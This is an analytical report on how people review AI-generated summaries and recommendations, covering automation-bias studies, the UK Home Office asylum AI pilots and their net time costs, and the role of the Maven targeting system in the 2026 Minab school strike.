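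Omissions were common, and the clinicians often disagreed about them. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary, but both confirmed only 2.8. An asylum caseworker and a claimant's lawyer would probably disagree more. A short list may also encourage a reviewer to check only its ten items, but this evaluation did not test that.

### What raises detection, and what doesn't

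The best direct evidence for a remedy comes from a trial of warnings. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test, and a score and traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others for diagnostic reasoning, though the true gain could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points.

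The trial didn't test the general accuracy figure and the traffic light separately, so we can't tell which made the difference. I suspect the traffic light is more useful, since it tells a busy reader where to look. But it was based on ratings from three other language models, so it would fail where all three make the same mistake. A green light on a wrong translation could then do more harm than no light.

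Source links may help reviewers who find that a cited passage doesn't support the AI's claim, but mislead those who find one that seems to. Chanda and colleagues asked doctors whether the cited sources supported each AI answer. When the AI was wrong and the doctor saw no supporting source, the doctor kept a right answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When at least one source seemed to support the wrong answer, the doctor kept the right one in only 8 of 23. Every doctor saw the links, so the study can't show whether having them is better than having none. Doctors already persuaded by an answer may also have read its sources generously.

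Links also do little to reveal omissions, because they lead from the summary to the record. To find what a summary leaves out, a reviewer has to start with each important passage of the record and check whether the summary includes it. *OmitEHR* works in that direction, and *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) proposes showing lawyers both omissions and unsupported claims.

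Software can check some references, but it raises many false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, and GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors when it could search for the cited cases. Its overall score implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were wrong. A lawyer could tolerate that for a ten-page brief, but an office checking thousands of documents might soon start ignoring the warnings.

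Asking reviewers to make their own judgement before they see the AI's output doesn't solve the problem. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the doctors all committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and still gave up 17 of 48 right answers. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews trials of AI advice to doctors, describes a 2026 trial in which AI helped both as a first opinion and as a second one. An analyst who can't read the original can't make a first judgement at all. A caseworker could list the main points of an interview before opening its summary, which should expose omissions, but this would use much of the time the summary was meant to save.

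Explanations have done little to help. *AI Consilium* cites one experiment in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased recommendations, and another in which explanations that contained errors made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnosis they were shown.

The Pakistani trial shows that general training in AI is not enough either, though the course may have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Experience in the underlying job offers partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

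No published trials seem to have tested whether planted errors or smaller workloads help reviewers catch mistakes in language-model text. Both are worth trying. Airport security already inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss. An office could plant errors in summaries in the same way. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her detection rate is about 60%. If she also found 12 real errors in that period, there were probably about 20 in total, and she missed eight. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The office would also have to remove every planted error before anyone acts on the text.

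### When people reject correct advice

Too much distrust also causes errors. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

Gosciak and colleagues found a milder version of this problem among caseworkers. Even when every chatbot suggestion was correct, caseworkers answered only 65% of hard questions correctly. Once the chatbot's accuracy passed about 80%, further improvements helped caseworkers less and less. Similarly, doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study adopted correct advice in only 64% of the cases where they had first been wrong.

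Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. The 45% figure is probably much too high, because the totals may include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a participant who started with the right answer and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice.

Low use of a tool can have causes other than distrust. At a New York health system, 75 staff used AI-drafted replies to patients only 19% of the time, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). But the software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply.

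### Do people and software do better together?

People with AI advice usually do better than people without it, but often no better than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a 2024 trial of 50 doctors in which those with GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which using AI clearly helped doctors, but again gave them no clear advantage over the AI alone.

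Chanda and colleagues' results fit this pattern. AI advice raised the doctors' accuracy from 71% to 83%. On the 192 questions that three doctors rated, the AI's own accuracy works out at about 88%. The 83% and 88% figures cover slightly different sets of questions, but the doctors probably lost some of the benefit by rejecting good advice.

These trials don't show that offices should remove the reviewer. Most used written cases instead of live consultations, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. A written case gives the model all the relevant facts in tidy form, unlike an asylum file or a batch of intercepts. A caseworker may know that a page is missing from the file, and an analyst may recognise a local nickname in the intercepts.

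A person working with software is most likely to outperform either one alone when the person has information the software lacks and can recognise when it matters. Translation may well be such a task, as the 2026 test of human-corrected machine drafts tentatively suggested. But the people who corrected those drafts could read the original text. A commander's staff who receive only the English translation cannot make the same corrections, however carefully they read it.

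## How can time saved early hide harm done later?

Software can save time in one office and create more work in another, because somebody has to fix the mistakes that reviewers miss. Pilot studies tend to measure the time saved and leave out the time spent on fixes. In its asylum pilots, the UK Home Office counted the minutes caseworkers saved, but it published no figures on appeals or the time specialists spent checking summaries.

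### Why the harm appears elsewhere

Time savings are visible immediately, but a wrong decision may take more than a year to surface. The Home Office tested its summary tool in two phases of eight weeks. Asylum appeals face delays of about 60 weeks, according to a parliamentary committee report that Beyond the Vote (2026) summarises. If a caseworker wrongly refused a claim during the pilot, the evaluators had probably finished before a judge could overturn the refusal.

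The later harm also falls on other organisations. Britain's National Audit Office concluded in 2023 that faster first decisions on asylum had created new backlogs in appeals and in requests to councils for help with homelessness, according to its *Four critical requirements needed for a fair efficient asylum system*. This was before the AI tools arrived, so it is evidence about speeding up one step of a process in general.

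Even the office that made a mistake may never hear about it. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the UK's independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, found that a change of computer system had left the Home Office unable to tell its decision-making units how appeals against their decisions ended.

Some wrong decisions are never counted as errors, because a refused claimant may not appeal and nobody appeals against a wrong decision in their own favour. In August and September 2025, a Home Office team examined 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 rested on too little evidence and were probably incorrect. Tuckett calls this a limited exercise, but a tribunal would not have caught any of the 37.

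### Working out the net benefit

A simple formula shows whether a tool saves time overall:

**Net hours = hours saved − hours spent checking − (extra wrong decisions × hours to repair each)**

"Extra" means on top of the wrong decisions staff would make without the tool. Harm to people needs to be counted separately, because no number of saved hours makes up for sending someone back to be tortured.

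Suppose an office uses software to summarise 10,000 files. The summaries save 20 minutes each, or about 3,333 hours in total, and checking them takes 10 minutes each, or about 1,667 hours. But 5% of the summaries (500) are faulty. Reviewers miss 40% of those (200), and a quarter of the missed faults change the outcome, causing 50 extra wrong decisions. If repairing each one takes caseworkers, lawyers and judges 40 hours, that adds 2,000 hours, and using the tool takes about 333 more hours than it saves. The office may still report a gain of 1,667 hours, because most of the repairs happen elsewhere.

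In this example, repairing one wrong decision takes as much time as the tool saves, on net, across 240 files, so the tool breaks even at about 42 extra wrong decisions. Modest changes to the assumptions can therefore turn the loss into a gain.

| Change to the example | Checking (hours) | Extra wrong decisions | Repairs (hours) | Net hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,667 | 50 | 2,000 | −333 |
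| Only 2% of summaries are faulty | 1,667 | 20 | 800 | +867 |
| Nobody checks | 0 | 125 | 5,000 | −1,667 |
| Checks take 15 minutes and miss 20% of faults | 2,500 | 25 | 1,000 | −167 |
| Each repair takes 10 hours | 1,667 | 50 | 500 | +1,167 |
| Staff alone would have made 30 such errors | 1,667 | 20 | 800 | +867 |
| Staff alone would have made 60 such errors | 1,667 | −10 | −400 | +2,067 |

Skipping the checks makes the loss five times as large. Slower, more careful checks halve both the loss and the number of people who get a wrong decision. But they use up most of the saved time, so the tool still has no net benefit, while a more accurate tool does.

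The last two rows matter because staff also misread files. In the year to October 2025, when the summary tool was not yet in general use, Home Office quality checks rated 6% of sampled asylum decisions as wrong and another 40% as unsatisfactory but with the correct outcome, according to Tuckett. At a 6% error rate, 10,000 decisions would include about 600 wrong ones, and a tool that prevented one in 12 of those would offset the 50 it caused.

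It is less clear whether summaries can prevent such errors. They could help a caseworker who overlooked something in a long transcript. But the inspectors also found interviewers who had not properly explored important facts, and a summary can't include information that the interview never gathered.

The formula counts no repair time for undiscovered errors, so the tool looks better when fewer errors are found. If only 10 of the 50 wrong decisions were discovered, repairs would take 400 hours and the tool would seem to save a net 1,267 hours, but the other 40 people would still be subject to wrong decisions. An office should therefore estimate the number of wrong decisions by checking a sample itself, because the number that others send back will be too low.

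### The Home Office's asylum pilots

The Home Office piloted two tools between May and December 2024 and published the evaluation in April 2025. One tool summarised interview transcripts, and the other answered questions using the department's notes on conditions in claimants' countries. Each pilot compared caseworkers who had the tool with colleagues who did not.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
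| --- | --- | --- |
| Period (2024) | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |

The Home Office picked two decision-making units for each tool because they were available, and it warns that they may not be typical. Caseworkers logged their own cases. The evaluation doesn't mention random assignment, so faster or keener staff may have ended up with the tools.

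The 23 minutes was 32% of the time spent reviewing the transcript, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes per case without a summary and 49 with one. The policy search saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 when the caseworker wrote the decision. The two tools' savings add up to an hour per case, but the pilots took place in different units, so they did not test the tools together.

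Specialists withdrew 9% of the summaries because they were inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The true share was probably higher, since the 9% includes only summaries with faults that specialists noticed. The Home Office did not publish how many of the faults were omissions or how serious the faults were.

Caseworkers had mixed views of the summaries. In the survey, 77% said a summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using the tool, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in the information provided. Critics and ministers have both repeated the 23% figure, but the survey had 26 replies, so this is about six people. A second survey got only six replies, and the Home Office left them out.

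Byline Times (2025) cites a report by the news outlet Context that half the caseworkers who tested the summary tool said it had given them incorrect information. The published evaluation doesn't contain this figure. If the figure is right, the specialists missed some errors, because caseworkers saw only summaries the specialists had passed. The figure could also include caseworkers who found only trivial mistakes, such as a wrong date in one summary out of ten.

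The evidence on the search tool's accuracy is weaker still. Users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries, and 79% of survey respondents were confident that it represented the country notes accurately. But users' confidence is a poor substitute for comparing the tool's answers with the notes, as Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion on the two tools, also points out.

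### What the pilots did not measure

The most important missing figure is the time specialists spent reviewing every summary. Checking a summary for omissions requires reading the transcript, which took caseworkers without the tool about 72 minutes. If specialists spent more than 23 minutes on each summary, the pilot used more staff time than it saved. The Home Office acknowledges that it could not assess value for money without a larger sample and the costs of full deployment.

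The pilots were also too small to show whether decisions got worse. Reviewers scored a sample of decisions and found similar results with and without the tools, but the evaluation doesn't give the sample size. If the summary tool had doubled the share of wrong decisions from 6% to 12%, reviewers would more likely than not have found no statistically significant difference, even if they had scored all 429 logged cases. They could not have detected the increase of half a percentage point in the invented example.

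The scoring may not have been reliable. Technical specialists in the decision-making units check quality, and senior caseworkers then assess the specialists' work. In the year to March 2025, which covers the whole pilot period, only 28% of those second checks on decisions produced a satisfactory score, according to the data in Tuckett. The inspectors also could not reconcile their own calculation that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory with the Home Office's figure of 62%.

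The evaluation's executive summary correctly says only that the tools "did not appear" to affect decision quality. The conclusion goes further and states that the summary tool did not affect it.

There is also a dispute about what the 23 minutes represents. Ministers say that caseworkers still read all the evidence. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the time saved was time spent on the transcript, so there is a saving only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This argument is strong but slightly overstated, because caseworkers told the evaluators that the summary worked as a refresher, and people read a long document faster when they already know what it is about. The pilot results don't show whether caseworkers read faster or skipped pages, and only skipping pages would be likely to cause more wrong decisions.

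### What happened after the pilots

The evaluation recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout, monitoring accuracy closely at first, and running a full evaluation afterwards. The Home Office had given the search tool to all its asylum decision-makers by July 2025, and the summary tool went into operation on 27 April 2026.

That week, the minister, Alex Norris, answered a question in Parliament about how the department would keep faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers. He cited regular quality checks on interviews and decisions, and caseworkers' duty to read all the evidence, according to Parallel Parliament. He did not mention having specialists screen summaries before use, which was the main protection in the pilot.

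Early results from live use are worse than the pilot's. Of the 203 live summaries that Home Office experts sampled, 22% failed, according to Electronic Immigration Network. In a second review of 56 summaries, 30 failed, or 15% of the original 203. If the sample was random, the rate of confirmed failures across all live summaries is between about 10% and 20%.

These rates aren't directly comparable with the pilot's 9%, because the marking has changed. Illingworth reports that a summary now fails if it isn't useful for getting to know a case or scores badly for consistency. Markers also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score on that can't make it fail. The pilot's 9% explicitly included missing information, so the live figures may understate omissions.

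It is doubtful whether the tools have sped up the system as a whole. Open Rights Group found that the Home Office made about 42% fewer first decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. A tool that saves 23 minutes is unlikely to have caused such a large fall. More plausible explanations are that the backlog had already shrunk and many caseworkers had left. But the figures show that saving minutes on one task does not necessarily lead to quicker decisions.

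Caseworkers were also divided on whether AI tools had made them more productive. Of the 137 who gave a view in the inspectors' survey of summer 2025, 55 agreed that the tools had, 38 disagreed and 44 were neutral. Most users had tried the policy search tool, because the summary tool was not yet in general use. Tuckett describes the search tool's effectiveness and reliability as "varied".

The Home Office still gives its critics much the same reply. In October 2026 a spokesperson said that trained caseworkers make the decisions, that the tools "cannot be used in isolation", and that the department monitors them regularly and will publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). A new evaluation would be useful, especially if it counted the time spent checking the tools' output and followed refusals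 through to appeal.

### How an error spreads through reused records

The formula assumes that a faulty summary can affect only one decision, which stops being true once the summary goes into a file that other staff will use. Hopkins argues in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* that the next reader of a file tends to start from an accepted summary rather than go back to the source. Hopkins draws on more than 17 years of experience in British policing and safeguarding rather than on data, but research on automation bias makes the claim plausible.

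Suppose a woman tells an asylum interviewer that police detained her in 2019 and again in 2021. The summary mentions only 2021. The caseworker refuses her claim for an unrelated reason, and the summary stays in her file. Two years later she makes a fresh claim and describes both detentions. A new caseworker compares her statement with the old summary, concludes that she invented the 2019 detention, and refuses her again because she seems dishonest.

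The omission had no effect on the first decision, so anyone evaluating that decision would have found no harm. In the second decision, it made a true statement look like a lie. She can't easily defend herself, because she has never seen the summary.

Copies of a mistake can also look like independent confirmation. If the refusal letter repeats the summary and a Home Office lawyer repeats the letter, the file contains three matching documents that all rest on one mistake. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting. In the dairy trucks example, a briefing and a database entry might both mention enemy vehicles, and a planner could take the entry as support for the briefing without knowing that both came from the same mistranslated message. Staff can reuse target records this way for years, which is one reason to ask how old the records were behind the 2026 strike on a school in Minab,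 Iran.

Reuse makes errors take longer to repair. Correcting the summary doesn't correct the letter, so somebody has to find every document that drew on the summary. If reuse raised the number of extra wrong decisions in the invented example from 50 to 75, the loss would grow from 333 hours to 1,333, not counting the time spent searching for copies.

Corrections can also hide a problem. A careful caseworker who notices that the software left out a detention will probably add it and move on. The file then looks as if the software got it right, and Hopkins points out that an office in this position can't tell a reliable tool from one whose errors its staff keep fixing. The time spent on these fixes should also count as checking time in the formula, but nobody has recorded it.

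Something like this may be happening at the Home Office. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. If most of the estimated 70,000 cases in that period had a summary and the experts' sample was representative, thousands of summaries would have failed. Caseworkers either didn't notice the faults or didn't report them, and we can't tell which from the inbox. Staff turnover adds to the risk, because decision-makers who leave typically do so after about 11 months and take whatever they have learned about the tool's weak points with them.

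Hopkins proposes four safeguards: keeping the source, keeping the AI's original draft, recording who changed what, and linking important statements to the passages behind them. He also wants offices to measure the "correction burden", meaning how often staff restore missing context, rewrite conclusions or reject an output. This would be easy to start, since software can compare a stored draft with the final version, but a person would still have to separate substantive corrections from stylistic changes.

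If the office keeps drafts, someone may later find the faulty version and use it. The office would need to mark that version clearly as superseded and keep it out of ordinary searches. Links would probably help later readers most. But in the woman's case, a link from "detained in 2021" might not have led the second caseworker to the page where she described 2019.

These safeguards also work only for software the office knows about. Tuckett's inspectors found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with those cases. Unless somebody marked the letters, a later reader cannot tell which sentences a chatbot wrote.

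## What did automated systems contribute to the Minab school strike?

Automated systems reportedly contributed to the US bombing of a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, but they almost certainly did not create the mistake that led to it. An American intelligence database still listed the school as a military site about ten years after the building was separated from the neighbouring base. People involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that the Maven Smart System recommended the site for attack and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. In the public accounts, nobody blames a language model for mistranslating or fabricating anything.

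### The attack

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning and that teachers phoned parents to collect their children. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, quotes accounts that said the first missile hit between 11:16 and 11:20, when many pupils were still waiting.

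Casualty figures differ. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County announced 156 deaths, down from an earlier 168. Iranian officials gave a figure of at least 175 in March, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180 in May. The lower figures are more reliable because they rest on names and, in the prosecutor's case, on DNA tests.

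Strong evidence indicates that US forces carried out the strike, although the United States has not formally accepted responsibility and President Trump said in the summer that he didn't think they had done it. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the US responsible by 11 March, and noted that no other country in the war uses Tomahawk cruise missiles. Experts thought fragments shown by Iranian state media were consistent with a Tomahawk, though TIME (2026) could not confirm their origin. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

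In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the US had intentionally targeted the school building, and rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the base had hit it by accident, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. But if the database listed the building as part of the base, an officer could have targeted it deliberately without knowing it was a school.

### What Maven and its language model do

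Project Maven began in 2017 as software that searched drone footage for possible militant hideouts. The company Palantir has since developed it into the Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data on one screen, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. An officer can select a target, see which unit is best placed to hit it, and get suggestions for the weapon and the route of attack. Maven can also produce ranked lists of targets, and new lists once damage reports arrive.

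People still approve each strike. Only some of Maven's products are language outputs, such as summaries of intelligence documents and recommendations to attack named sites. Maps and coordinates are not. An officer who sees "Revolutionary Guard facility" beside a recommended target is relying on those words, even if software only copied them from a database.

Anthropic's language model Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. What it did in Iran is disputed:

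- Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, according to The New York Times.
- Claude scans and summarises relevant documents, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.
- Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

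The third version is the least certain. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* attributes the suggested targets, their coordinates and their ranking to Maven, which Claude helps to power. If Claude summarises the documents on a site and Maven then ranks the site, reporters could easily credit the work to either system. Which system did which step matters to an investigator because a bad summary and a bad ranking need different checks.

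Nobody has reported that Claude summarised anything about the school. If it did, we would need to know which documents it received to judge the summary. Leaving out a document that described the school would be a serious omission. But if Claude received only the old database entry, even a perfect summary would have called the school a military site.

Other models may have been involved in the campaign. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that xAI's model Grok generated 2,000 of about 5,000 targets attacked in 96 hours. Woodcock and Dorsey did not investigate the reports themselves, and nothing links Grok to Minab.

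The poor accuracy figure that critics of Maven often quote is for image recognition. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) repeats these figures. They don't measure how often Maven's summaries are wrong or how often it repeats an outdated label. They also don't explain the Minab strike, because no account suggests that Maven misread a picture of the school.

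### How an old record became a target

The school building once belonged to the base. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up that separated the two. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that watchtowers were then removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was added on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post found that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

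The American record of the site did not change. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of potential targets, and each entry has an office responsible for keeping it up to date. A source told the Post that the office responsible for this site was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and that its automated replacement is years late.

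According to Woodcock and Dorsey, a former DIA analyst said in a television documentary that internal rules call for staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He said staff had fallen far behind and that managers knew this and accepted it. If the rule applied to this site, staff should have revalidated the entry at least once, and probably twice, after the fence went up.

One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. A US official separately told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the school as early as seven years earlier, and that other staffs and agencies did not learn of it. The two reports support each other, so this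 is one of the better-established parts of the story.

The Pentagon's no-strike lists, which cover places such as schools, hospitals and mosques, could have protected the school even with the wrong entry in the database. Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told Associated Press that staff knew these lists were out of date, and that work on updating them stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the Minab site before the strike, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

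By the same account, Maven then included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day. It is less clear how the site first got into the plan. A former senior defence official told the Post they would be surprised if it had not already been on a target list, since the US had planned for a war with Iran for decades. One of the Post's sources said the list identified the building as a factory, while another knew of an arms depot in the same area and wondered whether officials had confused the two.

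Officers at Central Command created the target coordinates from the DIA's outdated data, according to The New York Times. Maven also supplies coordinates, but nobody has said publicly whether it did so for this strike. The missiles hit what they were aimed at. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted at least eight impact sites across the compound, including the school.

### The review before the strike

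US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. This doesn't mean that anyone had only 86 seconds to review the school, because the Minab compound was a fixed site that planners would have selected well in advance. Albergotti writes that lawyers usually examine the target list, and people review each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab.

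An optional step called target vetting tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a campaign, according to The Decoder. Nobody has confirmed whether Central Command carried it out. Three people who know the process told the Post that older targets may not have had fresh vetting, given the speed and scale of the operation.

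A basic check would have been feasible. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to compare a target's description with a recent satellite image. Checking 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours, which 14 analysts could do in two 12-hour days. According to The New York Times, the DIA and the agency that handles satellite imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at American commands. Those analysts had other work, and proper vetting takes far longer than 20 minutes. But a playground and three public entrances should have prompted someone to look again.

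The evidence a reviewer checks matters even more than the time spent checking it. An officer who compared Maven's recommendation with the DIA's entry would have found that they matched. Most verification duties in military and civil rules, when they specify a comparison, require checking the output against the source record. This can catch an output error if the record is right, but at Minab the record was wrong, so a careful comparison would have added false confidence. Only newer evidence, such as a recent image, the 2019 note, or an internet search, could have exposed the mistake. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

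Under the law of war, planners must do everything feasible to verify a target, and here the feasible checks required little effort. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting career field had withered over two decades, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. Even if it is no excuse, that decline helps explain why a check that looks easy might not happen.

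### Differing accounts of AI's role

Explanations of the strike changed between March and October 2026, partly because different people gave them.

| Date | Who gave the account | What went wrong | Role of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 March | Officials familiar with the preliminary inquiry | Nobody verified outdated data | Unlikely to have caused the error |
| 18 March | Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign | Analysts missed changes in images and public information about the school | Not to blame, and might have caught the error |
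| September | People involved in the internal review | Outdated record, wrong classification, too little time | Heavy reliance on AI was one of several causes |
| 23 October | Retired General David Petraeus | Not addressed | Helped with targeting, but a person decided |

The March accounts come from The New York Times and Albergotti. The September account comes from Bloomberg, as relayed by EconoTimes and by Chennamkulath (2026) in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Petraeus was giving his own assessment at a conference, not speaking for the inquiry, so his remark adds little evidence. EconoTimes concluded at the time that AI's role remained unresolved.

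The accounts conflict less than they seem to. Every account that explains the error describes the record as out of date. AI can't be blamed for that, because the building stopped belonging to the base some time between 2013 and 2016, before Project Maven started in 2017 and Claude arrived in 2024. The remaining dispute is over whether the software made a wrong entry more likely to lead to an attack.

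Maven may have contributed to the strike by ranking the site higher than a human planner would have, or by letting staff prepare more targets for the first day, which made room for the site. Officers may also have taken a recommendation as a sign that somebody had already checked the site. This would be a familiar form of automation bias, and it fits the statement by Bloomberg's sources that some Central Command personnel had too much confidence in Maven. The sources also said that the software cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Nobody has said whether staff used the saved time to check targets or to add more.

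Woodcock and Dorsey make the broadest version of this argument. They say AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but it sped up the use of that intelligence and removed the delays in which people might have had doubts. They are probably right about speed, but delay alone doesn't produce corrections. Staff had most of a decade to correct the entry and never did, though they reportedly reviewed the building several times.

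Albergotti's claim that AI would be unlikely to make this error depends on what data the system has. A model with access to the internet and recent images might well have found the school. But if the Bloomberg account is correct, the AI system available to US forces recommended the site. Even with a capable model, software that draws mainly on an outdated database will repeat its outdated information.

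The same kind of mistake has happened without AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to identify a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. It was the Chinese embassy, and the resulting airstrike killed three people. According to The New York Times, military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. At Minab, officers may have made a similar assumption about the DIA, Maven, or both.

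On balance, the September account deserves the most weight, because its sources had worked on the review and had months of evidence that the officials in March lacked. But those sources were anonymous, and people inside a command under investigation might prefer to put some of the blame on software. "One of several causes" also leaves open whether the strike would have happened without Maven, and it may well have if the site was already on an old target list for the opening day.

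### What Central Command changed afterwards

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven system since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity and follow stronger procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

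These changes address the right problem because they use AI to check old records instead of passing them on. Software is well suited to comparing thousands of entries with recent images and public maps. Such a comparison could have identified the Minab school, and even a simple check against Google Maps might have.

The flags will still create work. Suppose a list has 10,000 targets, of which 100 are wrongly labelled. If the software flags 80 of these and also flags 5% of the correct entries, analysts get 575 flags, and only about one in seven is a real mistake. A good team could check that many, and preventing 80 strikes on the wrong buildings would be well worth the effort. But 20 wrong entries would go unflagged, and officers might trust them more than before. An enemy could also trigger false flags by marking a barracks as a school on public maps, so analysts can't simply remove every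 flagged site.

Zhang (2026) reported in July, in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, that Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. This is a concern because a flag that a target may be a school is useful only if someone has the time and authority to follow it up.

The new Maven also can't correct outdated information in the military's authoritative databases. This limit is there for a good reason, because if a model could edit the master record, one fabricated change could mislabel a school as a barracks for every user. But it also means a flag may stop one strike and leave the wrong entry in place for the next planner. The 2019 note failed in much the same way, because a correct observation in one system never changed the record in another. The limit is safe only if an analyst has to resolve each flag and update the database,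 and no published account describes such a rule.

### What the unpublished inquiry could settle

The Pentagon has long had the main facts about the strike. Its personnel knew within hours that the US was responsible, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). Investigators began interviewing service members in March, and Cooper said in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end". Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Senior officials reportedly planned to hold the report until after the 3 November elections, and it was still unreleased on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). After a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021,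 the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

The public doesn't know whether Central Command ordered the optional vetting, how old the newest image in the file was, how long anyone looked at the site, or whether Maven showed officers the date of the record behind its recommendation. If the screen showed a date of 2013 and an officer approved the target anyway, the main failure was human. The software's design deserves much more of the blame if the screen showed only a name, a rank and coordinates.

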